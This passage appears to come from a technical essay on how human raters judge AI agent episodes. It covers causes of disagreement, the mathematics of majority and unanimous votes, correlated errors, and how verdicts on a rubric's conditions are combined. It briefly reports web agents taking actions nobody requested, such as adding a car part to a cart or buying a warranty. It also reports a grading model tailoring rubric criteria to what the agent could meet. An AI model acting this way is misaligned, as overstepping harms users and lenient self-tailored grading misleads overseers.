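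So the table supports only the modest claim that trained raters with written criteria still disagree often enough to make a single verdict on an episode unreliable. It can't support, for example, the claim that people agree more about robots than about websites.

### An audit of 100 failures

An agreement rate does not show why two raters disagreed. Finding out requires going back to the recordings, as DeepMind's team did in 2022. Its test for agents used scenes from earlier play between people. An agent took over at a set moment in each scene and tried to carry out the instruction. People had attempted the same scenes, and raters had judged those attempts too. The team randomly selected 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures and worked out what had gone wrong in each.

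| Who was responsible | What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Made no attempt | 25 |
| Player | Was clumsy or not paying attention | 19 |
| Player | Ran out of time | 13 |
| Player | Could not control the character | 2 |
| Rater | Marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Rater | Was very strict about what counts | 15 |
| Rater | Judged an ambiguous case | 15 |

Of the 100 failures, 59 were the players' fault and 41 came from the rating. Only 11 of those 41 were plain mistakes. In the other 30, the rater had a reason for the verdict, but another reasonable person might have passed the attempt.

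Raters judged that the average person succeeded on about 73% of the scenes, although experts could get close to 100%. If the sample is typical, correcting the 11 mistakes would raise the average to about 76%, and also passing the strict and ambiguous cases would raise it to about 84%. An agent that scores 76% would therefore be above the average person if the human score is 73%, but below if it is 84%. The team wrote that its agents appeared to have reached the average human level on this test.

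A major limitation of the audit is that it covered only attempts that raters had failed, so it could not find attempts they had wrongly passed. The team also had to use judgment to sort the cases, particularly between strictness and ambiguity. Still, the audit is the only study here that counts the reasons for disagreement, and its categories are a good starting point. The web studies add two causes that hardly appear in it: evidence that raters miss and extra actions that nobody requested.

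### Slips and missed evidence

Slips are the simplest cause of disagreement. A rater misreads the instruction, clicks the wrong marker or places a marker at the wrong moment. Another rater is unlikely to make the same slip on the same episode.

Overlooked evidence is a different problem, because several raters can miss the same thing. A web agent's recording contains many screenshots, and the decisive one may be somewhere in the middle. One of Rosset's raters described an agent's attempt to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters and sorted by price, and the rater was inclined to pass it, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose.

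The same rater gave other examples. In one, the agent had to list the neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn, and it found the page and the names but never gave the list to the user. In another, the agent reported the services at some parcel collection points. They sounded like services such places normally offer, so the rater filled the gaps with background knowledge and only later noticed that no screenshot showed them.

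Raters made these admissions after seeing a model's verdict and its reasons, which most often led them to change a success to a failure. In the Playhouse audit, the known mistakes were successes marked as failures, but the audit could only have found mistakes of that kind, so the two findings don't conflict. The admissions suggest that raters of long web recordings tend to give credit to an agent that seems to know what it is doing.

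Some errors are so small that most people would miss them. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that was asked how well an image-captioning model performed. It reported a 6.2% improvement on one measure, but the page it had read gave 2.8%. Raters who don't look up the number will all pass the answer.

Raters sometimes disagree because the recording doesn't show the evidence they need. In the simulated house, they disagreed about how many objects there were, often because an object stayed out of sight unless the player explored the room. Watching more carefully cannot fix this. Lù and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving their raters access to the website itself.

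### Strictness

Some raters saw exactly what happened but applied a stricter standard. In the Playhouse audit, these raters failed players for typing an unnecessary message in the chat. They also rejected rows and shapes in which an object was not upright, such as a potted plant lying on its side. The plants were in a row, as instructed, so whether a fallen one makes the attempt a failure depends on what the rater thinks the setter would accept.

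A team can also tell its raters to be strict. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) evaluated SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in commercial video games. Typically five judges rated each video, and each judge had played that game for at least 16 hours. The team told them to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then carried out the instruction.

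Experienced players carried out a set of tasks in the space exploration game No Man's Sky to show what a good score would be. Judges who did not know they were watching people passed only 60% of the attempts. The SIMA agent scored 34%, and a version that could not read the instructions scored 11%.

Abi Raad and colleagues attribute the 60% success rate to hard tasks and strict criteria. Some players failed because they did something unnecessary before the task, such as opening the starship's menu when told to recharge a mining tool, which a person playing for fun would hardly notice. They add that even a perfect player might not reach 100%, because judges disagree on the more ambiguous tasks. They do not report how often the five judges agreed, so it is impossible to say how many of the 40% were clear failures and how many were split decisions.

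A rule like this one settles in advance how to judge an agent that makes a mistake and then recovers, which otherwise divides raters. But it shifts some of the disagreement to which actions are irrelevant. Looking around a room before picking something up, for example, could be a pointless detour or a sensible way to find the object.

Raters can also disagree over how strictly to read the details of a web task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant table through one booking site and the agent uses another, or the agent might report a price of $5.95 as $6. Rosset and colleagues decided that a reasonable user cares mainly about getting the table and would forgive the rounding, though they acknowledge that users differ in which conditions they treat as strict. A team that writes down such decisions can get its raters to agree more often, but some of that agreement comes from raters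 following the team's judgment.

### Ambiguous words, colours and endings

In other cases the instruction allows several readings. The 15 ambiguous episodes in the audit were mostly about colour and number. Raters disagreed over whether an object was pink, or whether it was white or off-white. If the instruction was to lift the pink cushion and the player lifted one between pink and another colour, a rater has to decide whether it counts as pink.

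Words for distance, such as "near", work the same way. Robot simulators use a fixed threshold, so the check always gives the same answer. In the tasks Valle and colleagues used, one object is near another if it is within 5 centimetres, and no two objects start less than 15 centimetres apart. A person who sees a can come to rest 7 centimetres from an apple might well call that near, but the program would fail the robot.

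Questions on the web can be incomplete in a less obvious way. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025 is being held. The conference had a main venue and a second one in Mexico City. An answer that names only the main venue satisfies someone who wants to know where to fly, but it is incomplete for someone who lives in Mexico.

These studies differ on what an agent must do when told to buy something. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon figure on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, which they count as a failure because the user had asked for a purchase. Rosset's team has a rubric for a similar task, buying a face wash on Amazon. Under one criterion, the agent should proceed up to the point of purchase but not beyond it, because it should not spend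 money without clear permission. An agent that stopped at the checkout page would meet that criterion, but Lù's raters would presumably fail it.

It can also be unclear when an attempt ends, as with the robot that poured out the ice and then knocked over the cup. In each of these cases, one reading may be better than the other, or there may be no single right verdict. A later section covers this.

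### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can do everything in the instruction and also something the user didn't ask for. In one of Rosset's examples, the user wanted to compare two shops' delivery prices and times for a car part. The agent put the part in the shopping cart, though the user could still get the comparison.

Raters may miss such an action because a task's list of criteria doesn't include things that should not happen. Rosset and colleagues found that a rubric cannot list in advance every way an agent might overstep, so their automated verifier goes through the recording a second time to look for oversteps. A human rater who only checks the listed criteria has no reason to do the same.

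Raters who notice the action may still disagree about how it should affect the verdict, and the projects' rules differ too. Lù and colleagues asked their raters separately whether the agent succeeded, whether it did unnecessary things that could have unintended effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. An agent that buys the right product and several irrelevant ones is marked for side effects, but that mark doesn't decide whether it succeeded. In Rosset's scheme, an unrequested extra such as the warranty nearly always makes the outcome a failure. SIMA's judges would fail the agent if the extra action came before the task.

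An attempt with an extra purchase can therefore count as a success in one dataset and a failure in another, even if every rater follows the rating instructions correctly. This may explain some of the 8 successes that Rosset's expert rejected, but not the phone screenshot, where the agent opened the wrong item.

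## When can a majority or a unanimous vote be trusted?

If one rater's verdict on an episode is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several raters and count the votes. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues did this for *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), in which they trained a model to recognise success. Their data included 546,887 episodes from DeepMind's simulated house, and where raters disagreed, the majority decided. To mark the moment of success, they took the median of the first success frames chosen by the raters who passed the episode. If two raters pass an episode at frames 300 and 500 and a third fails it, the label is a success at frame 400, with no record of the third rater's verdict.

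The reliability of a majority or unanimous vote depends on how often the raters err, how often the agent succeeds, and whether the raters make the same mistakes.

### Three raters who err independently

The classic argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose that every episode has a correct verdict, that each rater gives it with the same probability $p$, and that the raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If $p$ is above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of raters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

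With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are. The second case can happen in three ways, because any one of the three may be the rater who errs:

$$P_{\text{maj}} = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Let $p$ be 0.88, slightly below the nearly 90% balanced accuracy that DeepMind's raters reached on reference episodes. The two terms are then 0.68 and 0.28, so the majority is right 96% of the time, and the error rate falls from 12% for a single rater to 4%. All three raters agree on 68% of episodes, and they are wrong on only about one in 400 of those.

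The condition that $p$ exceeds one half can fail even when raters are accurate overall. People who are right on 88% of all episodes may be right less than half the time on a particular kind, such as those in which a gripper stops just above a bell. On those episodes, adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate. If three raters are each right 40% of the time, for example, their majority is right only 35% of the time.

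Raters also need to be about equally good. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 89% of the time, which is worse than the first rater alone. A later section covers ways of giving better raters more weight.

### When successes are rare

Verdicts that are 96% accurate aren't good enough to train on when the agent usually fails. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50 of 1,000 attempts. A single rater with 88% accuracy passes 44 of the 50 successes but also 114 of the 950 failures, so only 28% of the attempts the rater passes are real successes.

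A majority vote of three raters accepts 48 of the 50 real successes and 38 failures, so 56% of the accepted episodes are real successes. If all three raters have to pass an episode, they accept 34 real successes and fewer than two failures, which raises that share to 95%. But the unanimous rule keeps only 68% of the real successes.

The same calculation works for any number of raters and any number of votes required:

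| Votes needed for a success | Real successes kept | Accepted successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 2 of 3 | 96% | 56% |
| 3 of 3 | 68% | 95% |
| 2 of 4 | 99% | 42% |
| 3 of 4 | 93% | 89% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 78% |
| 4 of 5 | 89% | 98% |
| 5 of 5 | 53% | 99.9% |

Requiring four votes out of five gives higher purity and keeps more of the successes than requiring three out of three, though it takes two more raters. Requiring all five adds almost no purity and loses nearly half of the successes.

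At still lower success rates, even a unanimous vote is unreliable. If the agent succeeds once in a thousand tries and three raters with 88% accuracy all judge an attempt a success, they are right only 28% of the time.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The right number of votes depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $r$ be the agent's true success rate and $m$ the number of success verdicts minus the number of failure verdicts. If the raters are equally accurate and err independently, the odds that the episode is a real success are

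$$\frac{r}{1-r}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is 7.3 when $p$ is 0.88. The total number of votes doesn't otherwise matter, so an episode that passes by two votes to one is exactly as likely to be a success as one that a single rater judged and passed. For the agent above, that probability is 28%.

A team should accept an episode as a success when the odds that it is one exceed the harm of a false success divided by the harm of a false failure. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, a unanimous vote of three raters for success gives odds of about 21 to 1, and a two-to-one vote gives odds of about 0.4 to 1. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the team should require a unanimous vote. A two-to-one vote is enough only if rejecting a real success is at least 2.6 times as harmful as accepting a false one. That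 could be true for a physical robot whose few successes took days to collect. It is less likely in reinforcement learning, where a false success rewards the agent for failing.

The best rule changes as the agent improves. With three such raters, and if wrongly recording a success is as bad as wrongly recording a failure, unanimity is best while the agent's true success rate is between about 0.3% and 12%. From 12% to 88%, the majority is best. Above 88%, one success verdict out of three is enough, because two mistaken failure verdicts are then more likely than a real failure that one rater mistook for a success. A team that never revisits the rule it set at the start of training will probably use the wrong one part of the time.

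To apply this, the team needs an estimate of $r$, and the raw share of success verdicts is a poor one. In the example a single rater passes 15.8% of episodes, three times the true rate. If $s$ is the raw share, then

$$r = \frac{s-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

which gives (0.158 − 0.12) / 0.76, or 5%. The correction depends heavily on $p$ when successes are rare. If the team believed that its raters were right 86% of the time instead of 88%, it would estimate a success rate of 2.5%.

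### Ties

An even number of raters can split evenly, so the team needs a rule for ties. In the table, if four raters vote and a tie counts as a failure, a success needs three votes, and 89% of the accepted successes are real. If a tie counts as a success, two votes are enough, and 42% of the accepted successes are real.

A tied vote has a margin of zero, so it leaves the odds of success where they were before anyone watched the episode. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, only 5% of its tied episodes are successes, so it is sensible to count ties as failures, as the DeepMind team did in 2020. For an agent that succeeds 89% of the time, this rule is a mistake, because 89% of its tied episodes are successes. With two raters per episode, its measured success rate is only 69%. Weak agents' measured rates fall much less, so the rule understates the gap between good and bad agents.

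Teams that use language models as judges also have to choose whether to count tied votes as errors or leave them out. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten model judges pick the better of two responses. For one comparison, they counted ties, which made up 13% of the pairs, as errors. The panel was right on 60.3% of pairs, below the 63% that its members averaged on their own. Leaving the ties out, as the team did in another comparison, would raise the panel's accuracy to about 69%.

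The simplest way to avoid ties is to have two raters judge each episode and send only the splits to a third, as Valle and colleagues did for their robot grades. This gives the same verdicts as asking three raters every time, since a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If each rater is right 88% of the time and they err independently, the first two split on 21% of episodes, so the team needs about 2.2 verdicts per episode instead of 3.

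The saving is larger under a unanimous rule, because one failure verdict is enough to fail an episode. Of the 1,000 episodes, 158 would go to a second rater and about 52 to a third, so the raters would give roughly 1,210 verdicts instead of 3,000. But the second and third raters would see a much higher proportion of successes, and they might become more lenient if they knew that a colleague had already passed every episode in their queue.

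### Errors that raters share

All of these figures assume that raters err independently, which they probably don't. Working separately and never seeing each other's verdicts doesn't make raters independent, because common causes also make votes go together (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Raters watch the same recording, follow the same guidelines and often learned the job from the same practice episodes. If one of them errs, the recording or the guidelines are more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to err too.

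Two simple models show what this does when each rater is still right on 88% of episodes overall. In the first, 20% of episodes are so unclear that every rater effectively guesses at random, and raters are right on 97.5% of the rest. In the second, every rater misjudges the same 5% of episodes, for example because the camera hides the gap between the gripper and the bell, and raters are right on 92.6% of the rest. In both models, the hard episodes are equally common among successes and failures.

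| Three raters, each right 88% of the time | Independent errors | 20% coin tosses | 5% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters' errors | 0 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Majority is right | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| All three agree | 68% | 79% | 81% |
| 5% agent: success by majority is real | 56% | 32% | 43% |
| 5% agent: unanimous success is real | 95% | 62% | 44% |

Raters who share errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct. When some episodes mislead every rater, a unanimous vote is hardly better than a majority vote at identifying real successes.

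High unanimity is therefore hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues used the majority vote of three people as the human reference for judging pairs of robot videos, and on one set all three agreed 78.5% of the time. If the raters erred independently, that rate would mean each was right about 92% of the time and the majority about 98%. But the coin-toss model produces almost the same rate of unanimity when the majority is right only 90% of the time. Some of those pairs, such as those where both robots failed, may well have been close to coin tosses.

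Adding raters helps only up to a point. With the coin-toss episodes, the majority's accuracy can't rise above 90%, however many people vote, because the majority will get half of those episodes wrong on average. According to the encyclopedia, the general limit is the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List proved that when jurors share the same evidence, adding jurors brings the verdict closer to the best reading of that evidence, which may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. Condorcet's theorem applies only when each juror has independent evidence. Raters who all watch one video are like jurors who hear the same witnesses in court.

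Dietrich and List also worked out how much a unanimous vote can prove. If the evidence misleads with probability $d$, whether the episode is a success or a failure, then as the number of raters grows, the probability that a unanimous success is real approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{d}{1-d}}$$

If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the video misleads raters 5% of the time, an episode that raters pass unanimously is exactly as likely to be a failure as a success, even with a thousand raters. To be 95% sure that such an episode is a success, the team would need evidence that misleads raters less than once in about 360 episodes.

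Better evidence can correct errors that extra raters cannot. A second camera beside the bell would help more than a fourth person watching the first camera. For web tasks, Lù and colleagues provided better evidence by giving their raters access to the website itself.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of votes. If $k$ raters have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\phi$, then

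$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

With no correlation between raters, $k$ raters count as $k$ independent votes, and with perfect correlation they count as one. If the correlation is $\phi$, the panel never counts as more than $1/\phi$ votes, however large it is.

The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models rather than people who rate agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators on each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The first five models supplied 90% of that.

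Kohli also reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three such datasets. The number of effective votes can't exceed $1/\phi$, so the average correlation between people's errors must have been 0.25 or less, lower than the models' on every dataset. People do seem to err more independently than models, but the comparison favours them, because a misreading that most people share would be in the answer key and not count as an error.

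Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among their ten judges, which makes the panel worth 3.5 independent votes. They warn that this effective number describes how much the panel's average verdict varies and does not predict how accurate the majority will be. For example, the two models in the table above have similar correlations, but the majority does better with misleading episodes and the unanimous rule does better with coin tosses.

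Shared errors can also make a difference between two agents look more certain than it is. An evaluator may mistakenly treat three raters' votes on 100 episodes as 300 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of this mistake with their ten judges on random sets of 100 pairs. In up to 28% of the sets, counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant winner when counting each pair once did not. An evaluator should combine the votes on each episode, then compare agents using one number per episode.

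A team can check its raters for shared errors by having several of them judge the same reference episodes, whose correct verdicts are already settled. If two raters are each 88% accurate and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1.4% of episodes, or about 7 out of 500. In the coin-toss and misleading-evidence models, both are wrong on 5% or more, which is at least 25 out of 500. The check will probably still understate the problem, because reference episodes tend to leave out ambiguous cases.

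### What is lost by keeping only unanimous episodes

A team can discard episodes with split votes instead of counting them as failures, which makes the remaining labels more accurate. In Kohli's main dataset of 1,000 items, the nine models were unanimous on 319 and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, their most common answer was right only about 63% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on practically all of the unanimous items, whereas these models were wrong on about 9% of them.

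Keeping only the unanimous items discarded two thirds of them. Unanimity also gets rarer as raters are added, even if all of them are good, so a team that hires more raters to improve its labels and keeps only the unanimous ones ends up with fewer labels. If raters are independent and each is right 88% of the time, three agree on 68% of episodes, five on 53% and ten on 28%.

The unanimous episodes are also easier than the full set the agent faced. In the coin-toss model, a fifth of all episodes are unclear, but only 6% of the unanimous ones are. In DeepMind's audit of 100 failed human attempts, 30 verdicts depended on strictness or ambiguity. A second or third rater would be most likely to dissent on these cases, so a unanimous set would contain few of them. A team that tests an agent or reward model on such a set will overestimate how well it performs in ordinary use.

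Discarding split votes can also distort an agent's score if successes are harder to recognise than failures. Suppose that raters correctly identify 95% of failures but only 80% of successes, and that the agent succeeds half the time. Three raters will agree unanimously more often on failures than on successes, so counting only unanimous votes gives a success rate of 37%. A majority vote on all episodes gives 45%, which is closer to the true 50%.

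Some filters are less strict than unanimity. Hossain and colleagues compared simple majority voting and a 75% supermajority with two filters that give less weight to votes from judges who tend to make the same mistakes. No single rule was best for every pattern of shared errors, so they used 100 examples with trusted labels to choose a rule for each new dataset. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, the chosen rule was always simple majority voting. Since the trusted examples are needed anyway to find out whether raters share errors, using them to choose the rule takes little extra work.

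### Would raters vote strategically?

Unanimity has another possible weakness that does not depend on shared errors. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer modeled jurors who care about the verdict and think about when their own vote matters. They showed that requiring unanimity can then cause high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may convict innocent people more often.

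Suppose three raters, each right 88% of the time, judge an agent that succeeds half the time, and an episode counts as a success only if all three pass it. If one rater thinks the agent failed, that rater's vote changes the result only when both of the others pass the episode. In that case, two votes for success outweigh one impression of failure, and the episode is a success 88% of the time. A rater who wants the final result to be right should therefore pass an episode that looked like a failure. If all three reason this way, a unanimous vote no longer means that three people saw a success.

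The temptation disappears if successes are rare. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the same reasoning gives a 28% chance that it succeeded, so the rater should stick with the failure verdict. In this example, raters have a reason to vote dishonestly in the case where unanimity is already too strict a rule.

In the laboratory experiments of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made jury-like decisions. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence. These individual votes matched the theory of strategic voting better than the groups' final decisions did. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theoretical model to juries whose members can talk to each other and that can end in a mistrial, and defends the unanimity rule on that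 basis. Discarding an episode because the raters split is more like a mistrial than an acquittal.

The model of strategic voting does not fit paid raters well. To vote strategically, they would have to care about the combined result and know how many others are judging the episode, how the team combines the votes and roughly how accurate their colleagues are. Most raters work alone through a queue of recordings. Rosset and colleagues' raters, for example, did not see anyone else's verdicts.

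Raters' pay gives them a more direct reason to vote dishonestly. If a team rewards raters for agreeing with one another and the agent follows the instruction in only 5% of episodes, a careful rater with 88% accuracy agrees with a similar colleague on 79% of episodes. A rater who marks every episode as a failure without watching agrees with that colleague on 84%. Paying for accuracy on reference episodes with the same success rate does not fix this unless the team scores each rater separately on successes and failures.

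## How should verdicts on the parts of an instruction be combined?

Many instructions contain several conditions, and raters who agree about most of them can still produce a confusing result. Suppose a person tells a household robot to fetch the red cup, leave the plate alone and be back within a minute. Three raters watch the recording, and each says the robot failed a different condition.

| | Red cup fetched? | Plate left alone? | Back within a minute? | Did it follow the instruction? |
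|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rater B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rater C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, yet all three raters say that the robot did not follow the instruction. A team that takes the majority vote on each condition and works out the result from those votes records a success, but a team that uses only the raters' final verdicts records a failure.

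Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) gives an example with the same pattern of votes. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Different majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but each employee doubts one of these claims and so votes against the sacrifice.

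Every rater's answers imply that the robot failed, but two raters contradict each complaint, so failure is not necessarily the safer verdict. Suppose each rater judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, all errors are independent, and an agent that fails always breaks exactly one condition. If the agent succeeds on half of its attempts, an episode with these answers has a 90% chance of being a success. If it succeeds on only 5%, the chance is 32%, and failure is the better guess.

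### No voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve this. When at least two raters judge at least two conditions and whether both hold, no rule can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for any combination of answers, as long as each rater's own answers are consistent.
- It gives every rater the same weight.
- It decides each question only from the votes on that question, and decides all questions in the same way.
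- It answers every question, and its answers fit together logically.

Majority voting breaks the last requirement in the table above. A unanimity rule never contradicts itself, but it leaves a question open whenever the raters split on it. Any rule the theorem covers will fail for some set of answers, but not necessarily in every episode.

A team therefore has to give something up. It can let a senior rater decide, which gives up equal weight, or have the raters discuss the recording until their views align. Majority voting gives consistent verdicts if the raters differ only in how strict they are, because the majority then always matches the middle rater, whose answers are consistent. The raters in the table are each strict about a different condition, so none of them is in the middle.

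Requiring a larger majority also prevents contradictions. With three conditions and a final verdict, the majority must exceed three quarters, so if there are three raters, all of them must agree. In the red cup episode, the raters would then agree that the robot failed, but not on which condition it failed.

The most practical solution is for the team either to vote on the conditions and derive the final verdict from the results, or to vote on the final verdict and ignore the votes on the conditions.

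### Which vote is more often right?

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared these options for a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Voting on each condition is always more likely than voting on the final verdict to reach the right answer for the right reasons. It is usually also more likely to reach the right answer for any reason, but voting on the final verdict does better when there are few voters, they are not very accurate, and candidates rarely meet the conditions.

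The exception occurs when a rater's mistakes still lead to the correct final verdict. For example, if the robot brought the wrong cup, a rater who mistakenly thinks it brought the right cup but moved the plate will still correctly conclude that it failed. Such verdicts make a vote on the final result more accurate, and they are common when raters are careless and the agent usually fails. Many agent evaluations meet both conditions, and they often have three raters or fewer.

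The next table shows the difference for the robot's three conditions, with three raters, independent errors and failures that break exactly one condition.

| | Vote on each condition | Vote on the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 90% accurate per condition: successes accepted | 92% | 82% |
| Raters 90% accurate per condition: failures accepted | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Raters 70% accurate per condition: successes accepted | 48% | 27% |
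| Raters 70% accurate per condition: failures accepted | 13% | 6% |

Voting on each condition is more lenient than voting on the final verdict. If most raters pass the whole episode, those same raters pass every condition, so voting on each condition accepts every episode that the other method accepts, plus some others. If wrongly accepting an episode is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, voting on each condition is the better method when the agent's success rate is above a threshold, which is about 7% for the better raters and 26% for the worse ones. Above that threshold, it makes fewer mistakes overall.

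Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, searched for the best of all reasonable rules for combining verdicts on two conditions. When they gave false successes and false failures equal weight, voting on each condition was the best rule for any number of raters if raters were right on each condition more than two thirds of the time. Voting on the final verdict was never the best rule, though it sometimes beat voting on each condition. When false successes count more, raters need to be more accurate for voting on each condition to be best. If a false success counts nine times as much as a false failure, they must be right at least 90% of the time. Raters also need to be more accurate when successes are rare, because there are more failures to accept by mistake.

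Raters might also vote strategically. A rater who thinks that the robot moved the plate could mark the cup as wrong too, to make sure that the episode fails. But *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) showed that if voters share the goal of a correct decision, voting on conditions can do at least as well as voting on the outcome under any majority requirement short of unanimity. This is because voters can always mark every condition as met or every condition as unmet, which is equivalent to a single vote on the outcome. The advantage becomes small with many independent voters.

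The result can also depend on how finely the team splits the instruction. Suppose the person asks for a red or orange cup, and one rater sees the cup as red, another as orange and the third as pink. If the team votes on "red" and "orange" separately, both lose by two votes to one and the cup fails. If it votes on "red or orange", the cup passes. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this problem but don't solve it. A team can at least decide how to split the instruction before anyone watches the recording.

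Judging conditions separately can also show what raters disagree about. Kress-Gazit and colleagues' improved definition of success treats pouring the ice and putting back the cup as different conditions. With that definition, the three people who disagreed about the robot that knocked over its cup after pouring out the ice would probably have found that they differed only about the cup.

### From rubric points to a verdict

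Rubrics raise the same choice. Suppose each of the red cup robot's three conditions is worth one point, and each rater gives the robot two points out of three, or 0.67. Rosset and colleagues add up each rater's points, then apply their 0.8 cutoff to the median of the raters' scores, so the robot fails. If they settled each condition by majority and then added the points, the robot would score three out of three and pass.

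With a fixed cutoff, the number of conditions also matters. If the instruction had five equally weighted conditions and each rater found one of them unmet, every rater would give a score of 0.8, and the robot would pass.

A badly written rubric can change the verdict on the same behavior. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then for songs by any of the performers on Spotify. A language model wrote a nine-point rubric that gave three points for things the user had never requested: ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent supplied none of them and scored 5/9 (0.56), a failure. With these "phantom criteria" removed, it scored 5/6 (0.83), a success.

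Criteria that the instruction didn't ask for can also help an agent. An agent that earns two points out of three fails, but if the rubric gives two more points for opening the right websites, the same agent gets four out of five and passes.

The paper's other examples combine several changes. In a hotel search, the score rose from 2/8 to 9/9, but removing the two phantom criteria, worth four points, would alone have raised it only to 2/4. The rest of the rise came from rewriting and rescoring the other criteria. The agent got no points for finding the cheapest suitable hotel under the old rubric and full marks under the new one.

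Rosset and colleagues also stopped their model from writing and scoring a rubric in a single step, because it tended to tailor the criteria to what the agent could meet. People who write criteria after watching an attempt may well do the same, which is another reason to write them beforehand.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Suppose a rubric gives five points for identifying the right neighbourhood and five for searching for hotels there. An agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood and then searches it competently may lose all ten points for one mistake. To avoid this double penalty, Rosset and colleagues judge each step by the information the agent had at the time, so this agent would keep five points. In a real case, an agent was asked to find the net worth of the person with the longest surname across two boy bands. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for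 that, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth.

That seems fair as a judgment of process, but the user still has the wrong person's net worth. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, are concerned with the opposite mistake, in which an answer earns points for a criterion although the condition that gives it value has failed. They reduce those points instead of keeping or cancelling them all. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the share of its points that counts is

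$$h\,\bigl(a + (1-a)\lambda\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the estimated probability that the agent met the criterion, judged alone, and $a$ is the estimated probability that it met the prerequisite. $\lambda$ is the fraction of credit the agent keeps if the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only if the prerequisite is met. If choosing the right neighbourhood is a strong prerequisite, an agent that certainly chose the wrong one gets one of the five points for a good hotel search. If the raters are evenly split about the neighbourhood and the team sets $a$ to 0.5, the agent gets three.

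Lv and colleagues trained two language models with this method and tested them on medical, legal and writing tasks. One model averaged 72.6 with this method, 66.4 with a plain sum of points, and 64.0 with a rule that cancelled all credit after a failed prerequisite. The three methods ranked in the same order for the other model. The cancelling rule probably did worst because one mistaken judgment about a prerequisite cancels the credit for everything that depends on it.

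When a criterion doesn't apply in the circumstances, Rosset and colleagues leave it out of the score, as in the example of the organic blueberries. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, similarly scores a criterion for handling errors well as 0 if no errors occurred, rather than the +1 given for a pass.

Raters must agree on whether a conditional criterion applies before anyone combines their scores. Suppose the robot has to bring a cup, worth three points, and rinse it first if it is dirty, worth two. It brings the cup without rinsing it. A rater who thinks the cup was clean gives 3/3, and a rater who thinks it was dirty gives 3/5. The median is 0.8, so the robot passes, although neither rater thinks it did 80% of the job. It would be better to vote on whether the cup was dirty and then score the episode.

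### Conditions that act as vetoes

When a rubric adds up points, success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. A robot that breaks the plate but brings the cup within a minute gets two points out of three, the same as a robot that keeps the plate intact but brings the cup ten seconds late. If the plate matters most, a robot that breaks it should fail regardless of its other points.

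*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, does this with a factor $G$:

$$r = G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For each criterion that applies, $w_i$ is its weight, and $v_i$ is 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not. $G$ is 1 if the agent met every mandatory requirement that applies and 0 otherwise, so failing any one of them makes the whole score zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly softer veto, which allows an answer to meet one essential criterion only partly, but not two.

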